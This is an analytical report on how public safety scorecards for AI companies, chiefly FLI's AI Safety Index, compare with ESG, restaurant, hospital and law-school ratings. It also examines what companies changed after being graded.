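Investors have faced this problem for longer with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which several firms, including S&P Global, publish and which often conflict. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six ESG raters in *Aggregate Confusion* and found that the correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly. For credit ratings, the correlation is about 0.99. Credit raters all predict the same event, a failure to repay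 debt, while ESG raters have to decide for themselves what good performance means.

Later studies also find a lot of disagreement. In *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing*, the highest correlation between any two of the four raters was 0.504. Some pairs had negative correlations, meaning that companies that one rater scored higher tended to score lower with the other. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that correlations often fall below 0.60.

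To find the causes, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices. They estimated how much weight each rater gave to each category, and could reproduce the original ratings with an accuracy of 79 to 99%. They then divided the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Share | Example from AI scorecards |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: judging the same thing by different evidence | 56% | Judging child protection by a company's partnerships or by court cases |
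| Scope: covering different things | 38% | Grading only safety frameworks, or benchmark results too |
| Weights: giving the same things different importance | 6% | Counting governance as a quarter or a sixth of the score |

Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. One of FLI's reviewers called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding. Changing the weights would not reconcile these judgements, because they rest on different evidence.

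If AI scorecards resemble ESG ratings, people focus too much on arguments about weights, and agreeing on what counts as evidence would help more. This applies mainly to differences between scorecards. FLI's seven reviewers all read the same sheets on the same indicators, which rules out most differences in scope, so weights and strictness probably explain more of their disagreement.

AI safety scorecards agree more closely on the order of companies than ESG raters do. Eight companies appear in both the White House study and SaferAI's, and the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.86. But eight is a small sample, and both studies give credit only for what companies publish, so the rankings could be similar because the same few companies publish the most.

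Scores for the same company can look very different. Anthropic's framework got 34% from SaferAI and a B- from FLI's reviewers, who used SaferAI's list of indicators. FLI's reviewers had a newer version of the framework, but the difference in standards probably matters more, because SaferAI compared AI companies with industries that have managed deadly risks for decades.

Berg and colleagues also found that a rater who gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others. After they accounted for the company and the category, this effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. FLI's reviewers could easily do the same, since they know which company they are grading and may grade it in several domains. Anthropic led five of the six domains in July 2026. It may have been better in all five, but some reviewers may also have given it the benefit of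 the doubt because they already thought of it as the careful company. Hiding the names wouldn't help much, because anyone on the panel would recognise Anthropic from its documents. Giving each domain to a different set of reviewers would help more, though FLI would need a larger panel.

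## What public grades have done in other industries

An imperfect grade can still change what a company does, but only if somebody acts on it. Local governments, health departments and advisers to investors have graded restaurants, hospitals and polluters for decades. Economists have studied those grades with proper comparison groups, which is hard to do with nine AI companies.

### How a grade could change a company

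A bad grade can hurt a company through outsiders, or it can work on the people inside.

| Who responds | What they might do | What this needs |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buy from a rival with a better grade | They see the grade when they choose, care about what it measures and have an alternative |
| Investors | Refuse money or ask more for it | They expect poor safety to cost the company money, or object to it on principle |
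| Staff and recruits | Leave, or turn down a job | They have other offers, and the grade tells them something that friends inside the company haven't |
| Regulators and legislators | Inspect low scorers or write new rules | They have the legal power and trust the grade enough to defend using it |
| Senior managers | Improve out of pride | They respect the grader and share its idea of good practice |
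| Teams that write policies and run tests | Copy what the grader rewards | The criteria are specific, and the team has the budget to meet them |

Customer pressure is probably weaker in AI than in restaurants. A dirty kitchen makes the diner ill, but a model that helps someone build a weapon mostly hurts people who never bought it, so even a well-informed customer may have little selfish reason to switch. A grade can still influence a company through pride and learning, even if no outsider reads it.

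### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county responded within weeks by requiring restaurants to display their latest hygiene grade in the window, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers rarely saw the results. Under the new rule, a score of 90 or more earned an A, a score in the 80s a B and one in the 70s a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 had to display the score itself.

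*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) matched inspection records to tax data for 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not measurably change when it became cleaner or dirtier. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and fell by about 1% at C-grade ones. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth roughly $13,000 more in annual sales than a B. The study compared these restaurants with ones still waiting for their first inspection under the new rule, which should have been similar because inspectors visited at random times.

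Hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where the county's rule was compulsory. This estimate is less certain than the one for revenue. Every restaurant got a card at its next inspection, so Jin and Leslie had no comparison group without cards and relied mainly on scores from before and after the cards were introduced. They also had to allow for two changes in the scoring rules.

Some of the rise in scores came from lenient inspectors. After the grade cards were introduced, suspiciously many restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie think inspectors ignored violations at restaurants that would otherwise have narrowly missed an A. But faults in the buildings themselves, such as poor ventilation or damaged walls, also fell by about 19%. Inspectors can't easily overlook these faults, because the next inspector would see them. So restaurants probably did get cleaner, though not by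 as much as their scores rose. The Transparency Policy Project describes research by Daniel Ho of Stanford Law School that found similar problems elsewhere, with grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, and restaurants there could choose whether to display their cards. Their scores rose almost as much, by 3.9%. But these restaurants still had compulsory inspections, and many probably expected compulsory display soon, so the result may not carry over to a scorecard that relies on voluntary answers.

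Maricopa County in Arizona adopted voluntary grade cards in 2011, with less impressive results. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade posted online. Among restaurants that earned an A, the cleanest were less likely to post it than those that had only just earned it. The researchers' best explanation is that some excellent restaurants don't post their grade in order to show that they don't need it. This is another reason for graders not to assume that every company that withholds information is hiding a poor result.

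Where customers see a grade also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a San Francisco project that put the city's hygiene scores on Yelp, the review site. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A special alert for the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to get a second one. FLI publishes its grades in a report, which customers are unlikely to be looking at when they sign up for a chatbot.

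### The dispute over food poisoning

In their best-known result, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. Their two comparison groups were the rest of California and patients with digestive illnesses that don't come from food. Many other places then considered restaurant grades, and *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited this result in 61% of the debates it identified.

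Ho and colleagues had relied on the result when planning a trial of restaurant grades near Seattle. They then extended the Californian records from 5 years to 26 and found another explanation. A large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one egg ranch, had struck Southern California in the mid-1990s and was fading across the region by 1998. That year, the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

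Ho and colleagues then tested Jin and Leslie's method by pretending that the other southern counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. The method should have produced no effect, since those cards didn't exist, but it produced one about as large as in Los Angeles. When they instead used those counties as the comparison group, the estimated effect of compulsory cards shrank to about a 4% fall, with a margin of error from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 17%.

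Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline was still pronounced when they compared Los Angeles with central and northern California. They suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties, in which case comparing Los Angeles with those counties would hide the effect. Ho and colleagues had tested for this and found no significant sign of it. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, since salmonella cases in Los Angeles were already falling in 1995. But in an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues conceded that the better methods could miss even a substantial effect, so it remains unclear whether the cards prevented any illness.

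They didn't dispute the findings on revenue and inspection scores. But researchers with thousands of restaurants, compulsory inspections and detailed hospital records could not establish that the grades had made people healthier. It will be much harder to show that a scorecard for nine companies has made AI safer.

### Rating polluters from the outside

KLD Research & Analytics, a firm that rated companies for socially responsible investors, is a closer parallel to FLI because it judged companies from outside, without inspecting their factories. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) used an expansion in KLD's coverage that gave many companies their first rating at a time they hadn't chosen. Companies with poor environmental ratings later reduced their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none.

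Chatterji and Toffel had expected the strongest response from companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain, an idea reflected in the title of an earlier version of their paper, *Shamed and Able*. A poor rating is embarrassing, but a company may put up with it if improving would mean rebuilding its factories.

Shame may not be the only reason companies respond to grades. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) tracked emissions at companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 and at companies that remained unrated. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's business school, they found that companies responded to being rated whatever rating they received. Managers may pay more attention to pollution once they know their company is being rated.

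A good rating can also lead a company to behave worse. BYU Marriott (2022), the business school of Brigham Young University, describes a study in which two of its professors looked at 379 companies in the 1990s, when such ratings were new. Charitable giving fell by 25% after companies got high marks for philanthropy. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022), the researchers say this was contrary to expectations and argue that a high mark can be unwelcome when the rater's values differ from those of the people a company wants to please. An AI company whose investors want it to move faster might react the same way to a good safety grade.

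Chatterji, Levine and Toffel compared KLD's ratings with companies' pollution and violations of environmental rules, and found mixed results. KLD's "concerns" summarised past performance fairly well and weakly predicted later pollution. Its "strengths" didn't accurately predict pollution or violations. This matters for grading AI companies because many of FLI's indicators give credit for strengths such as a published policy or a promise. If the same is true of AI companies, reviewers should give more weight to a documented failure than to a well-written framework.

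### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rate for heart bypass surgery. Surgeons could lower their rate by operating better or by operating on healthier people. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see risks that don't appear in the data.

A hypothetical hospital shows how much this can matter. Suppose it operates on 80 low-risk patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 high-risk patients, of whom 10% die. It can expect 2.8 deaths in 100 operations. If it turns away half of the high-risk patients, it can expect 1.8 deaths in 90 operations, so its death rate drops from 2.8% to 2% even though its surgeons are no better. If the ten patients it turned away get a less effective treatment and 15% of them die, the expected number of deaths among the original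 100 patients rises from 2.8 to 3.3.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied all elderly patients at risk of needing heart surgery, whether or not they had an operation, because hospitals can choose whom they operate on. They compared changes among these patients in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states over the same years.

After the report cards appeared, hospitals in the two states performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the cards didn't cover. Patients and hospitals also became better matched, which was a benefit. On balance, though, Dranove and colleagues found that the report cards increased the use of medical resources and led to worse health, particularly for sicker patients. They concluded that the cards had done harm "at least in the short run". The long-run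 effect could differ, because surgeons can turn away a patient immediately but may need years to improve their technique.

The blog Healthcare Economist (2012) points out that both the improvements and the avoidance of difficult patients seem to occur only when surgeons' report cards are public. Keeping the figures private would therefore probably have prevented both.

### Law schools that worked on their ranking

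In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied a different kind of gaming, among American law schools responding to the annual rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. They relied largely on interviews, asking deans, administrators and professors what they did and why. They had no unranked schools for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much the rankings changed the schools' behavior.

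The ranking used the entrance-test scores of only full-time first-year students, so some schools steered applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes. It also used the share of graduates in work, and some schools gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs. Others moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, which raised the school's figures without improving its teaching. Careers staff had to track down graduates to ask whether they had jobs, which left them less time to help students find work.

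A large part of each school's score came from a survey of its reputation among academics and lawyers. Many respondents knew little about most of the schools, so the previous year's ranking could shape their answers. A school might then rank high partly because it had ranked high before. FLI's reviewers know far more about the companies they grade, but they have also seen the earlier grades, and several helped set them.

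### Which of these conditions AI scorecards meet

Grades did the most good where someone with access checked the results, readers could act on them, and the easiest way to get a better grade was to do the job better. The bypass report cards show that access alone is not enough. The states counted real deaths, but surgeons controlled which patients were counted.

| | Restaurant cards | Bypass report cards | FLI's Index |
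|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An inspector's visit to the kitchen | Deaths after surgery | Company documents, voluntary answers, news and some test results |
| Who can act on the grade | Diners at the door | Patients and the doctors who refer them | Mainly legislators, business customers and staff |
| A cheap way to score better | Keep food at a safe temperature | Avoid the sickest patients | Publish a missing policy |

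FLI doesn't meet the condition about access for most of what it grades. Its reviewers can't visit a company unannounced and look at its logs, the way a hygiene inspector can check a restaurant's fridge. The benchmark results in the Index are an exception, because outsiders can test a public model without the company's help. Reports from embedded evaluators could become another exception, although OpenAI can limit what its evaluators see and publish.

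Readers can act on the Index to some extent. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers could ask about a low grade, and a researcher with several job offers could turn down a company because of its grade. Legislators can do more, because they can require every company to adopt a practice. But no law makes Anthropic or OpenAI display its grade to customers, and most of the people a dangerous model might harm aren't customers, so they can't respond to a low grade by taking their business elsewhere.

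Companies could make many cheap improvements by copying the best parts of one another's safety frameworks, but the cheapest improvements are often changes to documents. A restaurant that fixes its fridge gets a better score and safer food at once. Publishing a whistleblowing policy also raises an AI company's score, but the policy protects employees only if managers follow it. Delaying a profitable release or giving a safety team more computing power costs much more, and a reader of public documents may not be able to tell whether the company has done either.

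Most of the conditions for gaming are present, because AI companies write most of the documents that reviewers read, decide which tests to run and choose which survey questions to answer. Avoiding a demanding test because the result might look alarming in a system card would be the equivalent of turning away a sick patient. FLI's written standards discourage this by requiring state-of-the-art tests for an A in Risk Assessment. The Index is also harder to game than the law-school formula because reviewers can choose their own weights.

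If AI companies respond as restaurants, polluters and hospitals did, they will probably start with changes that take little effort and are easy for a grader to see, such as publishing policies and completing surveys. Changes to training, internal use or release dates would be much stronger evidence that a grade had improved safety, but companies would need more pressure than embarrassment to make them, probably from a regulator or a large customer.

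## What AI companies did after they were graded

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has graded the same seven AI companies in three consecutive editions. The table leaves out the first edition, from December 2024, because FLI changed many of the indicators after it. A dagger marks each edition in which the company answered FLI's survey.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change over the year |
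|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 † | 2.66 † | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 † | 2.31 † | 2.28 † | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 † | 2.01 † | +0.25 |
| xAI | 1.23 † | 1.17 † | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 † | +0.26 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 † | 1.12 † | 0.88 † | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

The average of the seven rose from 1.40 to 1.64, then fell to 1.47. Over the year it gained 0.07 points, about a quarter of the gap between a C and a C+.

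### Why the scores are hard to compare

Some of these changes probably have more to do with FLI's method than with the companies. Z.ai and DeepSeek made the biggest gains in December 2025, the first edition in which reviewers received a summary of Chinese regulation. Two reviewers also joined the panel, including Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. FLI credited DeepSeek with some progress because its employees had become more outspoken about severe risks and the company had helped set standards. But DeepSeek still had no safety framework, and a gain of 0.65 points seems large for what it had done. Its score fell by 0.55 points in July 2026, after Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman had left the panel and Robert Trager had joined.

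The Future of Life Institute also moved indicators between domains. In July 2025, it counted lobbying under Governance & Accountability. In December, it put companies' engagement with safety laws under Information Sharing, along with three new indicators. Google DeepMind, which reviewers criticised for its lobbying, rose from D to C- in Governance & Accountability and fell from B to C in Information Sharing. Anthropic, which had been friendlier to regulation, fell from A- to B- in Governance & Accountability. Moving the indicator could have produced roughly these changes even if the companies had done nothing, though other things changed too.

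In July 2026, FLI added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to its Current Harms category. Meta's grade in that category fell from D+ to D-, and reviewers cited its record on child safety. Meta may have become less safe, or FLI may have started counting harms it had previously left out.

### Whether answering the survey raises a score

In July 2026, the companies that answered the survey averaged 1.83 and the others averaged 0.58. A year earlier, the three that answered averaged 1.32, lower than the 1.46 average of the four that didn't. Much of the reversal came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which already ranked first and third when they began to answer.

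Tracking each company as it starts or stops answering is more informative, but it gives mixed evidence that answering raises scores. Google DeepMind gained 0.32 points in the edition when it started answering and Meta gained 0.22, while xAI lost 0.52 when it stopped. But Anthropic gained only 0.03 when it started, and the score of DeepSeek, which has never answered, changed by more than any of theirs in both editions.

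If answering the survey directly raised a company's score, the effect should appear first in Information Sharing, where taking part is an indicator. Meta rose from D- to D+ in that domain, which accounts for about 0.1 of its 0.22-point gain, and xAI fell from C to D. But Google DeepMind's grade in the domain fell in the edition it joined. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework by July 2026, and reviewers noticed that it took severe risks more seriously after a change of leadership, so its score might well have risen without the survey. Answering probably helps a little, but three companies joining and one leaving are too few cases to show how much.

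### Who published a whistleblowing policy, and when

The Index has its best claim to influence on whistleblowing policies, because FLI asked for something specific and one company then did it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements become public |
| October 2024 | Date in the file name of a public copy of OpenAI's policy |
| December 2024 | FLI publishes the first Index |
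| 17 July 2025 | FLI tells Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their policies |
| 30 July 2025 | The AI Whistleblower Initiative starts a campaign asking for the same thing |
| September 2025 | Anthropic endorses SB 53, California's AI safety law |
| 2 December 2025 | FLI reports that Anthropic has promised to publish |
| By 18 December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a policy |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

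The Index can't have caused OpenAI's publication, because OpenAI seems to have published before the Index existed. Press exposure is a much better explanation, as both FLI and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, suggest. The Information reports that OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned.

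Anthropic's case is more promising, and shows a scorecard working as one would hope. After an earlier request, FLI's survey asked why the company's policy was private. In an answer that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, Anthropic pointed to its website and wrote that it expected "to share more publicly in the near future". It kept that commitment within weeks.

However, Anthropic did not say in that answer why it had published its policy, and it had other reasons to do so. SB 53, which was about to take effect, requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers and breaches of the law. The Future of Life Institute doesn't list publication among the law's whistleblowing requirements, but a company that has to write or revise a policy anyway may find it easy to publish it. Anthropic had also signed the EU's Code of Practice,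 which gives publishing a whistleblowing policy on the company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture.

The whistleblowing campaign began less than two weeks after the July Index, according to WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblowing organisations. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes lobbying "both in public and behind closed doors". More than 35 people and groups signed up, including former employees of AI companies.

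The effects of the campaign and the Index are hard to separate because each helped the other. The campaign's appeal, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, cites the Index as support. It wrongly names Mistral, which FLI didn't yet grade, among the companies the Index had criticised, and it leaves out Meta. The AI Whistleblower Initiative in turn supported FLI's research on the quality of companies' policies. If Anthropic published because of outside pressure, the two groups probably share the credit.

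The same pressure had much less effect on the other three companies that FLI had asked to publish their policies. By June 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not done so, though Google DeepMind did describe its policy in the survey. Meta told FLI that it was developing a way for staff to report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. That phrase also appears in SB 53, which suggests that Meta's lawyers were working from the law rather than the Index. One company, which The Information doesn't name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

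### A published policy and a good one

Anthropic's policy covers only breaches of its safety framework, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative raised questions about how far the policy protects research partners and other outside workers. Publishing the policy helped by making those questions possible, but it doesn't mean the policy is good. The initiative warns that its own transparency ratings don't assess a policy's content.

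In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute separately scored the content of each company's whistleblowing arrangements from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, using survey answers as well as public documents. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google DeepMind 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Google DeepMind's unpublished policy scored slightly higher than OpenAI's published one. Anthropic got full marks for covering AI-specific concerns, but zero on both acknowledging reports within seven days and having a separate channel for complaints about executives.

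All nine companies scored zero on measuring whether their whistleblowing systems work, for example by tracking how many people suffer retaliation after reporting a concern. Such data would be much better evidence than the policy itself. Transformer raises the practical concern that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company against a complaint.

Anthropic got no obvious reward for publishing its policy, either. Its grade in Governance & Accountability fell from A- in July 2025, when the policy was private, to B in July 2026, when it was public, although the domain's indicators changed in between.

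### What FLI asked for and what it got

FLI's requests in 2025 went beyond whistleblowing. The table compares some of them with what companies had done by the evidence cut-off in June 2026.

| FLI's request | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a draft safety framework | xAI | Published a full framework in August 2025 |
| Answer the survey | Meta | Answered |
| Answer the survey | DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Didn't answer |
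| Publish the safety framework promised in Seoul | Z.ai | Not published |
| Lobby less against state AI safety laws | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Both still fairly hostile to regulation, according to reviewers |
| Publish a concrete plan for controlling advanced AI | All | No explicit strategy, even at the three leaders |

The requests that companies met were mostly for documents and survey answers, as experience in other industries would suggest. It isn't clear that companies met them because FLI asked. FLI itself links the new and updated frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe.

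Safety research is harder to produce for show than a policy document. By the Index's count, Anthropic published 20 papers relevant to extreme risks in 2025, up from 11 the year before. But OpenAI fell from 12 to 9, Google DeepMind from 11 to 9 and Meta from 5 to 1. A count of papers doesn't measure their quality, and FLI took over the counting from Zach Stein-Perlman partway through 2025. Still, the counts show no sign of a general increase after FLI began grading.

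### The weaker pause pledges

While some companies published more, four of them weakened their pledges to pause. These pledges are probably the hardest promises in a safety framework to keep, because a company that pauses could lose the lead to a rival.

Anthropic changed its pledge in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), it replaced its binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a new section of such recommendations and an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". FLI's reviewers found a similar pattern at other companies. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta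 had also backed away from its own.

There is a serious argument for conditions like these. If the most careful company stops alone, a less careful one may overtake it, and the world could end up worse off. But if every company waits for the others, their promises don't bind any of them in practice. In June 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development. FLI points out that they meant a pause that well-resourced companies in several countries would begin together on verifiable terms, and that neither offered to pause first.

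The grades hardly registered the retreat. Each cell below gives a company's grades in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026, in that order.

| Company | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C, C+, B- | D, D, D+ |
| OpenAI | C, C+, C+ | F, D, D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+, C+, C | D-, D, D |
| Meta | D+, D+, C- | F, F, F |

Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose in the same edition in which a reviewer accused the company of undermining everyone's frameworks. Reviewers based the B- partly on the framework's detailed thresholds, the named officer responsible for it, and outside review of risk reports. They might have given a higher grade if Anthropic had kept the pledge. But if FLI wants grades to deter companies from breaking promises, raising a company's grade after it broke one is close to the worst possible result. An indicator that compared each framework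 with its previous version and listed what the company had removed would make it harder to offset removals with better documentation.

FLI also recommended in July 2026 that Anthropic reverse the change. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July, still has the appendix on competitors. It came far too soon after the grades to count as a refusal, so the next edition will be a better test of whether Anthropic will follow the recommendation.

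The Existential Safety grades have stayed low. OpenAI rose from an F to a D+, but in July 2026 reviewers said the three leaders scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The reviewers still found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three. Every other company has received an F each time FLI graded it in the editions covered here.

### Who uses the grades

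Campaigners use the Index, as the whistleblowing appeal shows, and journalists report on every edition. Legislators, investors and employees who have publicly acted on a grade are much harder to find. The Future of Life Institute refers to "policymakers, researchers, and practitioners who rely on the Index" but doesn't name any. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* mentions that shareholder representatives asked Google to improve its whistleblowing systems, though it doesn't connect their request to the Index.

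eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests that business customers use the Index to judge a supplier's governance rather than to rank products. It also advises them to ask suppliers for test results, incident plans and an explanation of any important change to their safety commitments. This is sensible advice, and a large customer asking Anthropic why it had weakened its pause pledge might get a more careful answer than FLI would. But the recommendation isn't evidence that any customer has followed it.

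Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reports that Max Tegmark, who leads FLI, thought the industry had begun to take the Index more seriously. His evidence was that four of the five American companies now answered the survey, and he cited Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an improvement. In July 2026 he told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that taking part "shows that they care".

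He may know things from private conversations that outsiders don't. The public figures are less encouraging than he makes them sound. In July 2026, the number of American companies that answered stayed at four of five because Meta started answering and xAI stopped. The overall share fell from five of eight to five of nine. Companies may also answer out of concern for their reputation rather than for safety, though that concern is still useful to FLI.

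Mistral, which came last in July 2026, objected to its grade. It told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open models like its own, to which businesses can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that open models allow independent scrutiny and prevent a few companies from deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

Mistral is right about some indicators. For example, one covers stopping customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once anyone can download the model. But the Index also recognises that open models give outside researchers deep access. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai release open models too, and all three scored higher. Mistral could also publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy while still releasing open models.

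### How to find out whether the Index works

A better study would compare practices that FLI grades with similar ones that it doesn't. Before an edition comes out, researchers would list both kinds and record which ones each company follows. A year later they would check again and calculate:

*estimated effect* = *change in graded practices* − *change in ungraded practices*

Suppose companies followed 40% of the graded practices before the edition and 52% afterwards, while the share of ungraded practices they followed rose from 35% to 43%. The 8-point rise in ungraded practices is a rough estimate of how much companies would have changed anyway, because of general publicity about AI or pressure from customers. Subtracting it from the 12-point rise in graded practices gives an estimated effect of 4 percentage points.

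The comparison would still have weaknesses. FLI chooses indicators that it thinks matter, and legislators and campaigners are likely to push for the same things. Researchers could leave out any practice that a new law requires, but they couldn't easily remove the effect of campaigns, including FLI's own. FLI launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, between the third and fourth editions. The comparison could also underestimate the effect of grading, since a team that rewrites a policy to please FLI might improve some ungraded parts too.

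Choosing at random which recommendations to publish would solve most of this. FLI already publishes a few recommendations for each company. It could write eight for each of the nine companies, publish four picked by lottery, and give the other four to someone trustworthy to hold until the following year. People who didn't know which ones FLI had published would then judge which ones the companies had adopted. FLI would have to leave any recommendation about an urgent danger out of the lottery, because it couldn't responsibly withhold it.

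One edition would probably be too small. With 36 recommendations in each group, suppose that companies adopt 35% of the published ones and 20% of the others. Treating the recommendations as independent, the standard error of that 15-point difference would be:

√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 36 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 36) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. Over four editions, which would take about two years, the standard error would drop to about 5 points and a gap of that size would be fairly convincing.

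The recommendations should include publications and also changes in practice, such as finishing outside tests before a model goes into broad internal use. Embedded evaluators could check some of these changes if their agreements allowed it. In the meantime, someone could ask the people who worked on Anthropic's whistleblowing policy why the company published it when it did.
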